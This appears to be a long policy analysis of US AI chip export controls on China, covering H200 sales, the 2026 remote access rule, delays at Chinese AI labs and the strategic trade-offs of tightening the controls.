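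Deliveries came late and in small numbers. In January, Chinese officials told customs agents to block H200s, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter that blames Beijing's decision on Washington's policy changes. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had American permission by May but there had been no deliveries, and that in July Kessler described shipments as very few.

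Several large Chinese internet companies then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. The stored chips have about two thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At the assumed prices they would be worth at least $15 billion, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them among its recent sales to China. CNA doesn't identify their owners.

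On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecasts. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that she did not explain why. The sales came to about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The halt may not last, because Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive within a week of the announcement.

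### Why easing the rules did not bring buyers back

China kept replacing American chips with its own after Washington eased the controls, but its companies didn't do so freely. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier, CNA reports. Companies would not pay that if they had lost interest in American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

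Beijing allowed H200s mainly for training, where Chinese chips were weakest. In July 2026, according to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. The Information put total approvals at under 200,000 chips. This policy gives Huawei a protected market for inference, the work its chips do best, while the limited supply of Nvidia chips helps developers train the models that foreigners download.

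The two governments' rules may also have conflicted. Jordamøn writes that Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, while the American licences required the H200s to stay in China. If so, a Chinese company could not have used the chips without breaking one government's rules. This claim comes from a pseudonymous source, so it needs confirmation.

Critics conclude from both episodes that Washington had made itself an unreliable supplier. The H20 went from legal to banned to legal again within six months, which gave Chinese planners good reason to build alternatives. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, by contrast, thinks Chinese leaders decided long ago to build or steal the technology because they don't want to depend on democracies for it, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan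 Times. Beijing would be expected to block the H200 under either explanation, so the fact that it did doesn't show which is right.

The episodes do count against the proposal to sell China more chips to keep its developers on American hardware. This can't work unless Beijing lets the chips in, and in 2025 and 2026 it mostly did not. Critics who think Beijing might accept a dependable American supply would have to explain how Washington could promise one when the next president or scandal can change the rules again.

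The episodes also don't show what Chinese developers would do if they had plenty of chips. No one yet knows whether Moonshot or Alibaba would keep more models closed with another 600,000 H200s, because the chips stayed in Hong Kong.

### Delayed models after the remote access rule

The remote access rule of November 2026 tightened the limits on a source of compute that Chinese developers used. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes the effects on two of these developers, relying on anonymous sources close to the companies.

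Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessor. It did not appear on time, and one source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, the company instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

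Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers, so it is more exposed. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company expects the usual gap between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A source close to the company thought K4 might not come out until around mid-2027. Moonshot is now trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

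Large companies gave similar warnings in milder terms. Martin Lau warned that Tencent would train its Hunyuan models more slowly. That would be a noticeable change, since the company had released a major version about every two months in 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). Tencent expects little damage to its cloud revenue because its cloud mostly runs finished models. Its strategy chief said it can do this on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent was speaking to investors the day after its shares fell, so it had a reason to play down the damage, but its account fits the technical difference between training models and running them.

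Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that companies building applications have hardly noticed the rule. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, said that few of them train their own models, and that those that do don't need the best chips. These companies could sell their products abroad as before, at least until the models they build on become outdated.

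Lau's view supports both sides, since he expects the rule to slow Tencent now but speed up Chinese chip development later. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, also thinks the pressure could bring self-sufficiency forward, but adds that China is so far behind in chips that it "is going to take a while". So the dispute is mostly about how long the slowdown will last and how much foreign business Chinese companies will lose in the meantime.

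Smaller developers may not survive a long stall. Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek don't make a profit and need to release new models to attract investors, according to the December article in the Hindustan Times. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial services firm Morningstar, called stalling an "existential risk" for such companies. If he is right, the controls could reduce the number of Chinese companies that publish good model weights, which is the opposite of what critics predict.

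### DeepSeek trains on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's V5 is the most important test of whether Chinese chips can replace rented Nvidia ones. After failing to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, the company has been rewriting its software to run on Huawei's CANN instead of Nvidia's CUDA, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. People familiar with the work told the Wall Street Journal that success with V5 would indicate that Chinese chips can train leading models on a large scale.

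The remote access rule can't have caused this change. DeepSeek was already training V5 on Ascends the week the rule came out, and a company needs months to prepare its software for a new kind of chip. Earlier controls may have caused it, along with Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips and DeepSeek's wish not to depend on one supplier.

Training on weaker chips takes many more of them. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do about 2 quadrillion calculations a second on four-bit numbers. Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do 35 quadrillion, or 17 times as many, even by the lower of its two advertised figures. Huawei has put many of its chips into one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI estimates that the centre has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. The move to weaker chips also affects DeepSeek's users abroad, because it has led the company to limit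 its chatbot.

Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). He thinks it should become clear by then whether Chinese systems can keep long training runs going and produce models close to the best Western ones. In his view, that depends on how much use developers can still get from the Nvidia chips they have and whether Huawei's systems run reliably for long periods.

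Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants to see how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the change could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Chan thinks developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start.

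### How far Chinese models are behind

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. The Hindustan Times puts the usual gap at around six months. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models from all countries were three to six months behind the leading models.

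Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to about nine months, but doesn't explain how it reached this figure. It attributes the increase to American companies' defences against distillation, with the chip shortage as an additional problem, so the estimate doesn't measure what the remote access rule will do.

Index scores also show a wide gap, but they are hard to compare over time. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, so the new method could explain part of the apparent drop.

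A longer release cycle would increase a developer's average lag behind the best American model, even if its lag at launch stayed the same. Suppose that each new model is four months behind at launch (an invented figure) and that American models improve steadily. With six months between releases, the developer's newest model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With twelve months between releases, it is between four and sixteen months behind, or ten on average.

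The effect may be smaller for the country as a whole, because users can switch to whichever Chinese developer has released a model most recently. If three developers release models at evenly spaced times, and each goes from releasing every six months to every twelve, the maximum age of the newest Chinese model rises from two months to four, and the average gap grows from five months to six. The gap would grow more with fewer developers, so the failure of a smaller company could matter more than a delay at one.

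Whether foreigners use Chinese open-weight models depends on how those models compare with other open-weight models, not with the best closed model. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines has to choose one it can download, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads that group. But American developers are catching up in small models. Tom's Hardware notes that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, has the same score as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. The Qwen model came out several months earlier, so China would quickly lose its lead in this size class if its releases slowed.

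### Unused chips in Southeast Asian data centres

The rule also left data centres in Southeast Asia with computing power they could no longer easily rent to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported excess capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware. Bankers were reconsidering loans to Singapore's Aolani Cloud for Nvidia chips it planned to use for ByteDance. On 24 November, Washington put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia then told data centres not to rent space or provide services to any of the seven, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (The Straits Times, 2026).

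Critics would expect some of these operators to replace American suppliers with Chinese ones. However, The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that Kenanga, an investment bank in Malaysia, expects demand to come increasingly from American customers and from operators without ties to China. Adam Bin Mohamed Rahim, an analyst at another bank, RHB, thinks cloud providers may start buying from several chip suppliers, which would reduce their dependence on Nvidia. He did not say whether Chinese chipmakers would benefit.

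Operators with idle chips will probably lower their prices, which would help local companies that want to rent Nvidia chips. But the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, so companies there that want to buy their own may have to wait.

The rule may cost Nvidia little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10% to 14% of sales at the latest quarterly rate. Kress answered that total revenue would not suffer, because other customers were waiting for more chips than Nvidia could make. While that queue lasts, Nvidia can sell each chip that doesn't go to a data centre with Chinese tenants to another buyer, who may well be in a third country.

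### Why the first weeks prove little

The rule had been in force for only two weeks when the latest of these reports appeared. Existing operators have until February to get a licence, so Chinese developers could still have been using much of their rented computing power. Some suppliers did not wait for the deadline, including Oracle, which dropped a plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent in November, according to *Tencent* (2026) in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. But nobody knows how many licences BIS will grant.

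Stockpiles will delay the effects further. Tencent said in August 2025 that it had enough chips for years of training, ServerNews reports, and analysts believe that Alibaba and ByteDance also have large reserves. Beijing could release the H200s in Hong Kong if the shortage becomes too severe. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that some Chinese companies were trying to get around the rule by exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious Chinese ties. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks intermediaries may also rent capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

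The delays are hard to interpret because American companies' defences against distillation took effect over the same months. The clearest example is Z.ai's GLM-5.5, whose delay one source blamed partly on these defences. The model was already due in November, so a rule that took effect on the 19th of that month can have had little to do with the delay. Chan told VOA that the defences mostly affect the late stages of training, which developers use to improve existing models, while limits on rented computing power will matter most for the long first stage of training a new flagship. That suggests the rule's effect will show up later, in models such as Kimi K4.

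Reuters reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because it was getting less from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If it succeeds, the defences will have delayed it only briefly.

Developers were already slowing down before November. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research and new releases had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing power. If a model comes out late in early 2027, the delay could therefore be part of that earlier slowdown and not an effect of the rule. Models that are already public also stay available, so download or token counts may not change in response to the rule until users have something better to switch to.

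Governments don't have good data on the data centres either. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet know which operators had customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The planned disclosure rules may not help soon, because the ministry responsible for the data centre bill doesn't expect to present it to parliament until 2027.

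### What to look for in 2027

The two sides expect different results over the next year, and several of them have dates.

| Date | What to check | Would favour the backfire argument | Would favour its opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2027 | Who rents capacity that Chinese companies give up in Southeast Asia | Operators sign contracts for Huawei chips | American clouds and local companies rent the idle Nvidia chips |
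| End of March 2027 | GLM-5.5 | Z.ai has published the weights, and the model is within six months of the best American one | The model is still missing, or far behind |
| July 2027 | Kimi K4 | Moonshot has published it after training on Chinese chips | Moonshot has not finished it |
| During 2027 | DeepSeek V5 | DeepSeek trains it mainly on Ascends and narrows the gap | DeepSeek returns to Nvidia, or the gap grows |
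| November 2027 | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens, at least 53% a year earlier | The share holds or rises, although American open-weight models are as good | The share falls as Chinese models age |
| End of 2027 | Ascend chips in foreign data centres | A buyer who couldn't get Nvidia chips is running thousands of them | Huawei still sells nearly everything at home |

A single result could be misleading. If K4 comes out on time because Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips in Europe, the rule will have failed to stop the renting, but it will not have pushed Moonshot toward Chinese hardware. If K4 comes out late and closed, Beijing's proposed limits on exporting weights, rather than the rule, could explain why it is closed.

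Comparing developers would separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the defences against distillation. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. The defences affect both groups, but the rule should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more. Suppose the time between major releases grows by six months at Moonshot and by two months at DeepSeek. The extra four months would be a rough estimate of how much the rule delayed Moonshot, if the defences had slowed both companies about equally. With so few developers, one failed training run could produce the same difference, so the estimate would need several releases from each company, which will take until at least 2028 at the current pace.

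## How the effect changes the strategic value of the controls

The results due in 2027 may show how large the backfire effect is, but how much it should count depends on what the controls are for. American officials have given three main aims, and the spread of Chinese AI abroad affects each of them differently.

### What officials want from the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 rules to keep China from getting chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives similar reasons for the November 2026 rule, listing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Officials exempted recommender systems because they don't think these pose the same threat.

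The spread of Chinese AI abroad hardly affects the controls' military aim. A Brazilian bank that runs Alibaba's Qwen gives the Chinese army no extra computing power, and the army can't use a chip that Huawei ships to Cairo. Foreign customers could help the army indirectly by paying for research on better models, but free downloads bring in little money.

Another aim of the controls is to keep the United States ahead in the most advanced AI. McGuire says the goal is to maximise the American advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. He thinks China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the one clear American advantage. He adds that the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer that starts with enough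 compute but only doubles it each year would have less than a quarter of what it needs after two years. Foreign users matter to this aim only if their money and data help Chinese developers train the next model.

Officials also treat foreign use of American technology as a goal in itself. Jeffrey Kessler gave this reason for selling H200s to China. William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, said American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) gives three reasons why foreign use is valuable. Export income pays for research, a country whose companies run the infrastructure can cut off an adversary, and widely used models may influence what people believe, especially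 in schools.

Officials disagree about how to balance these aims against relations with Beijing. The Commerce Department resisted the remote access rule for some time, while the treasury secretary, the secretary of state and the US trade representative pushed for it, according to CNN reporting in the Hindustan Times article *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. President Trump said one of his two quarrelling secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up".

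### Weighing delay against foreign users

Whether a tightening is worth its backfire depends on four quantities:

- The delay is the number of months by which the tightening sets Chinese AI back. In the earlier example of a doubled release cycle, it was three months for one developer and one month for three developers taking turns.
- The share that moves is the part of foreign use that goes to China because of the tightening, in percentage points. Users who switch because a Chinese model is good or cheap for other reasons don't count.
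- The duration is how long those users stay. Most models on OpenRouter lose the majority of their users within a month, while American rural networks still had Chinese equipment after six years of removal work.
- The worth of a month's delay is how much foreign use a person would give up to get it. No data can supply this number, because it depends on which aim the person cares about.

A point-year is one percentage point of foreign use held for one year. Tightening is worthwhile if the months of delay times the value of a month in point-years is greater than the percentage points of foreign use that shift times the years the shift lasts. The numbers below are invented, but each is within a range that the evidence allows.

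| | Assumptions that favour tightening | Assumptions that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | 3 months | 1 month |
| Foreign use that moves to China | 6 points | 6 points |
| How long it stays there | 1 year | 2 years |
| Worth of one month's delay | 5 point-years | 5 point-years |
| Gain from the delay | 15 point-years | 5 point-years |
| Loss from the backfire | 6 point-years | 12 point-years |

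In the favourable case, the gain is two and a half times the loss, so an error of that size in any one of the four numbers would reverse the result. The estimate of how long users stay is the most likely to be that far off. One year is plausible for users who download a model, but a ministry that signs up for a Chinese cloud service may stay much longer. If users stayed for three years, the loss would be 18 point-years and the tightening would not be worth it.

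In the unfavourable case, the result depends on the length of the delay. A one-month delay is plausible if Chinese companies replace most of their rented computing power through Europe, Japan or smugglers. If they can't, and the delay is three months, the gain rises to 15 point-years, against a loss of 12.

The same facts can also justify opposite policies. Someone who cares only about the Chinese military would accept any loss of foreign users to delay it even slightly, while someone who cares only about keeping the world on American technology would reject any tightening that reduced the American share by even one percentage point. Castro and McGuire agree that the controls have held Chinese companies back, but they differ on how valuable that is and how long the effects will last.

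The comparison leaves out that a percentage point of market share in free chatbots matters less strategically than a point in national cloud contracts. It also omits that the delay makes Chinese models more outdated, which drives foreign users away, so the net shift could be toward American AI. In that case, tighter controls would both slow China's AI development and limit its spread abroad.

The effects also differ by rule. Limits on memory and chipmaking machines delay Chinese developers and leave Huawei with fewer chips to export, so at the chip layer they may involve no trade-off between slowing those developers and limiting the spread of Chinese AI abroad. Licence requirements for buyers in Indonesia or Brazil burden the buyers, and delay Chinese developers only to the extent that they stop chips being diverted to China.

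The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* helps explain this difference, although it deals with AI models rather than chips. In it, a restriction delays only those who cannot get a comparable capability another way. Its starting values, which are assumed rather than measured, have sophisticated adversaries finding substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, so that after a year 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders are still waiting. Something similar could happen with chips, since Moonshot can look for computing power in several countries and pay a high price for it, while an Indonesian research institute that wants its own servers may have to wait for its licence.

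### Keeping or tightening the controls

McGuire wants to keep the controls, and the Institute for Progress opposes selling China advanced chips. McGuire welcomed BIS's remote access rule as the first sincere attempt in eighteen months to close gaps in the controls, Hindustan Times reports. He answers the backfire argument by saying that selling chips to China would do more to spread its AI than the controls do. When he wrote in December 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes most of the gap to China's chip shortage. Three million H200s, shared equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, would have given each company 750,000, while the largest data centre at the time had the equivalent of about 275,000.

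According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Senate bills would go further by letting Congress review licences for AI chips going to China, having the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines. Of these measures, matching Dutch and Japanese limits would do the most to restrict Huawei's exports.

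Castro best answers McGuire by arguing that delays "are not the same as strategic success". A country that gains a few months still has to use them, for example by getting its own businesses and allies to adopt its AI, and the controls don't do that.

McGuire also seems to have misjudged Beijing. He thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. When Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing kept most of those out too. This makes his fear of a flood of H200s look less urgent, but it also suggests China will accept a longer shortage than he expected in order to build its own industry.

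### Selling China more chips

Nvidia and ITIF want American companies to keep selling to China so that Chinese developers continue to depend on them. Castro argues that every customer who leaves American platforms helps pay for a rival, and every programmer who learns Chinese tools contributes less to American ones. He says companies can't build billion-dollar businesses on technology they might lose under the next administration. He expects the controls to cause a short delay and a very long loss of customers.

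That is reasonable for chips, because programmers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's Ascend chips have little reason to rewrite it again for Nvidia. But the policy also needs Beijing's consent, which Beijing has mostly withheld. The sales would also give Chinese companies more computing power to serve foreign customers.

Castro weakens his own case when he says that China has an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused. If that were true, the controls would be causing little delay, which would support him. But there would also be no shortage pushing Chinese developers toward frugal, open models, and Huawei would have less trouble finding chips to export. Evidence from late 2026, when DeepSeek was limiting its chatbot to save computing power, points to a shortage.

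### Denying China while competing elsewhere

Lu and Winter-Levy would keep the limits on China and work harder to win customers in poorer countries. They think Washington has focused too much on restrictions and, when it does promote exports, on a few rich autocracies such as the United Arab Emirates. They propose concentrating on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, which have growing demand but lack the money to build everything themselves. Nigeria has more than 19,000 technology start-ups, but no large American cloud company had a full-scale data centre there when Lu and Winter-Levy wrote in July 2025.

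Lu and Winter-Levy would promote cloud services and models first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned 59% of the world's largest class of data centres in 2025, so American companies start ahead. A cloud provider can limit or stop a customer's access, but a seller can't recall a chip. Switching providers is also expensive, which would help whichever country arrived first. In return, they would ask governments for narrow commitments, such as following American export rules and removing Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems.

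The November 2026 rule makes this harder in two of their five countries, Indonesia and Brazil, where local companies now need licences to get their own advanced American chips.

The power to cut off customers also makes American cloud services unattractive to some governments. Sharma objects that American companies are offering the closed dependence that national AI projects want to escape. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, which gives ministries a concrete reason to worry. Lu and Winter-Levy accept that large countries will keep dealing with both the United States and China. If Washington insisted on exclusive partners, they write, it might have to settle for small ones such as Costa Rica or Uruguay.

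### Doubts about chips as a bargaining tool

The British think tank Chatham House doubts that either restricting chips or trading them for concessions will work for long. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get round the rules, developers find ways to use less compute, and countries increasingly compete over how quickly people adopt AI. It also criticises Washington for changing its policy, because suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan when one president tries to cap chip exports worldwide and the next allows H200 sales to China while Congress tries to tighten the rules.

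This adds a drawback that the four quantities don't measure. Allies who no longer trust Washington may build their own AI or buy from one another, so American companies could lose some foreign users without China gaining them.

Chatham House proposes that governments also limit the computing power available for training powerful models, restrict which queries people can run on finished ones, and check who uses advanced systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to evade all three than to evade one.

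Limits on queries and checks on users don't work for open-weight models, because nobody can see what people ask a model that they run themselves. These measures would therefore do little about the Chinese models that have spread furthest abroad, which are open-weight. Chips have worked as a bargaining tool with at least one buyer, G42, which gave up Chinese hardware to get Nvidia's. They failed with Beijing, which wanted its own chip industry more than it wanted H200s. Chips seem to be less useful in a negotiation when the buyer has an alternative or is determined to build one.

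### American open models as competition

If foreigners choose Chinese models because they are the best available to download, better American open models could win some of those users back without any change to the controls. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a RAND paper, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a source of soft power, the influence a country gains when others want what it makes. They note that the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models, which for the United States is a shift away from closed ones. They recommend more support for American open models, recalibrated export controls and incentives for companies to use permissive licences.

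Licences matter because a company abroad may want to build a product on a model without asking its developer's permission. Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3, but Sharma points out that Meta's licence for Llama also has a restrictive commercial clause. An American developer with simpler terms would have an advantage over both.

The download figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b suggest that foreigners will use a good American open model when there is one, but it is hard to get companies to make more of them. Sharma says American labs treat open models as a side project. This makes business sense, because a company that sells access to a closed model loses customers to its own free one. Nvidia has the opposite incentive because it earns money whichever model its chips run, and Sharma credits it with seeking national AI deals that other American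 companies won't pursue.

Publishing strong American models also helps Chinese developers close the gap at the frontier, because they can download them too. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models. An American open model far ahead of every Chinese one would give Moonshot a better model to distill from and undo part of the delay that the controls imposed. One that matched the best Chinese open model would help Chinese developers much less, and it might be enough to win over foreign companies that choose among downloadable models.

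### Cheaper loans and the American export programme

Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20% to 40% less than American ones, according to Lu and Winter-Levy, who attribute the gap to government support and price wars in China. To match those prices on a $10 million contract, an American company or the US government would have to cover $2 million to $4 million. China's state banks also lend on easy terms, as ZTE's credit for Ethiopia showed.

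The two main US lenders for this purpose are the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, and the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries. Lu and Winter-Levy want Congress to raise the Development Finance Corporation's lending cap and drop the income limits on where it can work. They also want the Export-Import Bank to offer cheaper loans for data centres, and one White House official to coordinate the effort.

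Loans don't increase the supply of chips, however. Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill, so a subsidised server for Lagos would probably mean one fewer for another customer. Financing may achieve more when it pays for cloud services and applications, because many small customers can share the same chips.

The Trump administration's main response is the American AI Exports Program, which officials now call the American SI Exports Program. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the terms. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Each group must name a target market and the foreign competition there. Officials prefer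 markets where American help could lead a buyer to turn down a Chinese supplier. This preference is close to what Lu and Winter-Levy wanted.

The programme's first results came on 16 November 2026, the day BIS released the remote access rule. The Commerce Department chose 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments, and any package a buyer chooses will get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for a single deal, without covering every layer.

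About a year after its launch, the programme had chosen sellers but still had to find them buyers. Salesforce, an American business software company and a member of one of the groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might have made a sale in another country without the programme. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against approving deals that companies would pursue without help. A fair measure of the programme would be the number of sales to customers who had a serious Chinese offer.

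The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a much larger deal that will allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, even $20 billion would buy 500,000 chips, with about twice the total computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China can't match an offer of that size. But Qatar, like the United Arab Emirates, can pay for what it wants, so the deal is weak evidence of what a poorer government, such as Kenya's, would do.

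### Limits on Chinese chips and models abroad

Washington has also tried to make Chinese chips riskier to buy. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance presuming that Huawei made its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips without a required American licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), anyone, American or not, who uses, sells, finances or services the chips therefore risks breaking US rules. The guidance doesn't reduce American companies' sales, and it probably contributed to Malaysia's retreat from its Huawei project. It works best on countries that depend on American technology.

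Chinese models are harder to restrict. Sharma writes that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the administration was reportedly considering putting the company on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

Moonshot already needs a licence for advanced American chips, and putting it on the Entity List would not by itself stop a programmer in Jakarta from downloading K3. Liability for hosts would affect American cloud companies that run Chinese models for customers at home and abroad. If their foreign customers moved to hosts elsewhere, including Chinese ones with spare chips, the American companies would lose the income and the models would keep spreading.

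On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". In *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, Su (2026) quotes the letter as evidence that the American government and its AI industry are at odds. By September, more than 230 companies and organisations had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to Sharma.

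The signatories had commercial reasons to object. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that they included chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud operators, which sell products people need to run open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with those models, did not sign. James also says that no signatory sells access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft signed and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud.

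*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the companies also warned that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese AI. That would be a danger if the limits covered all open-weight models, because American developers would stop publishing them while Chinese developers continued. The warning applies less to limits on Chinese models alone, which would leave American open models on the market.

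Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through the government's own purchases. In December 2025, for example, it ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. She would use only lists of products the government won't buy and inspections of both open and closed models. A foreign ministry could still choose any model it liked.
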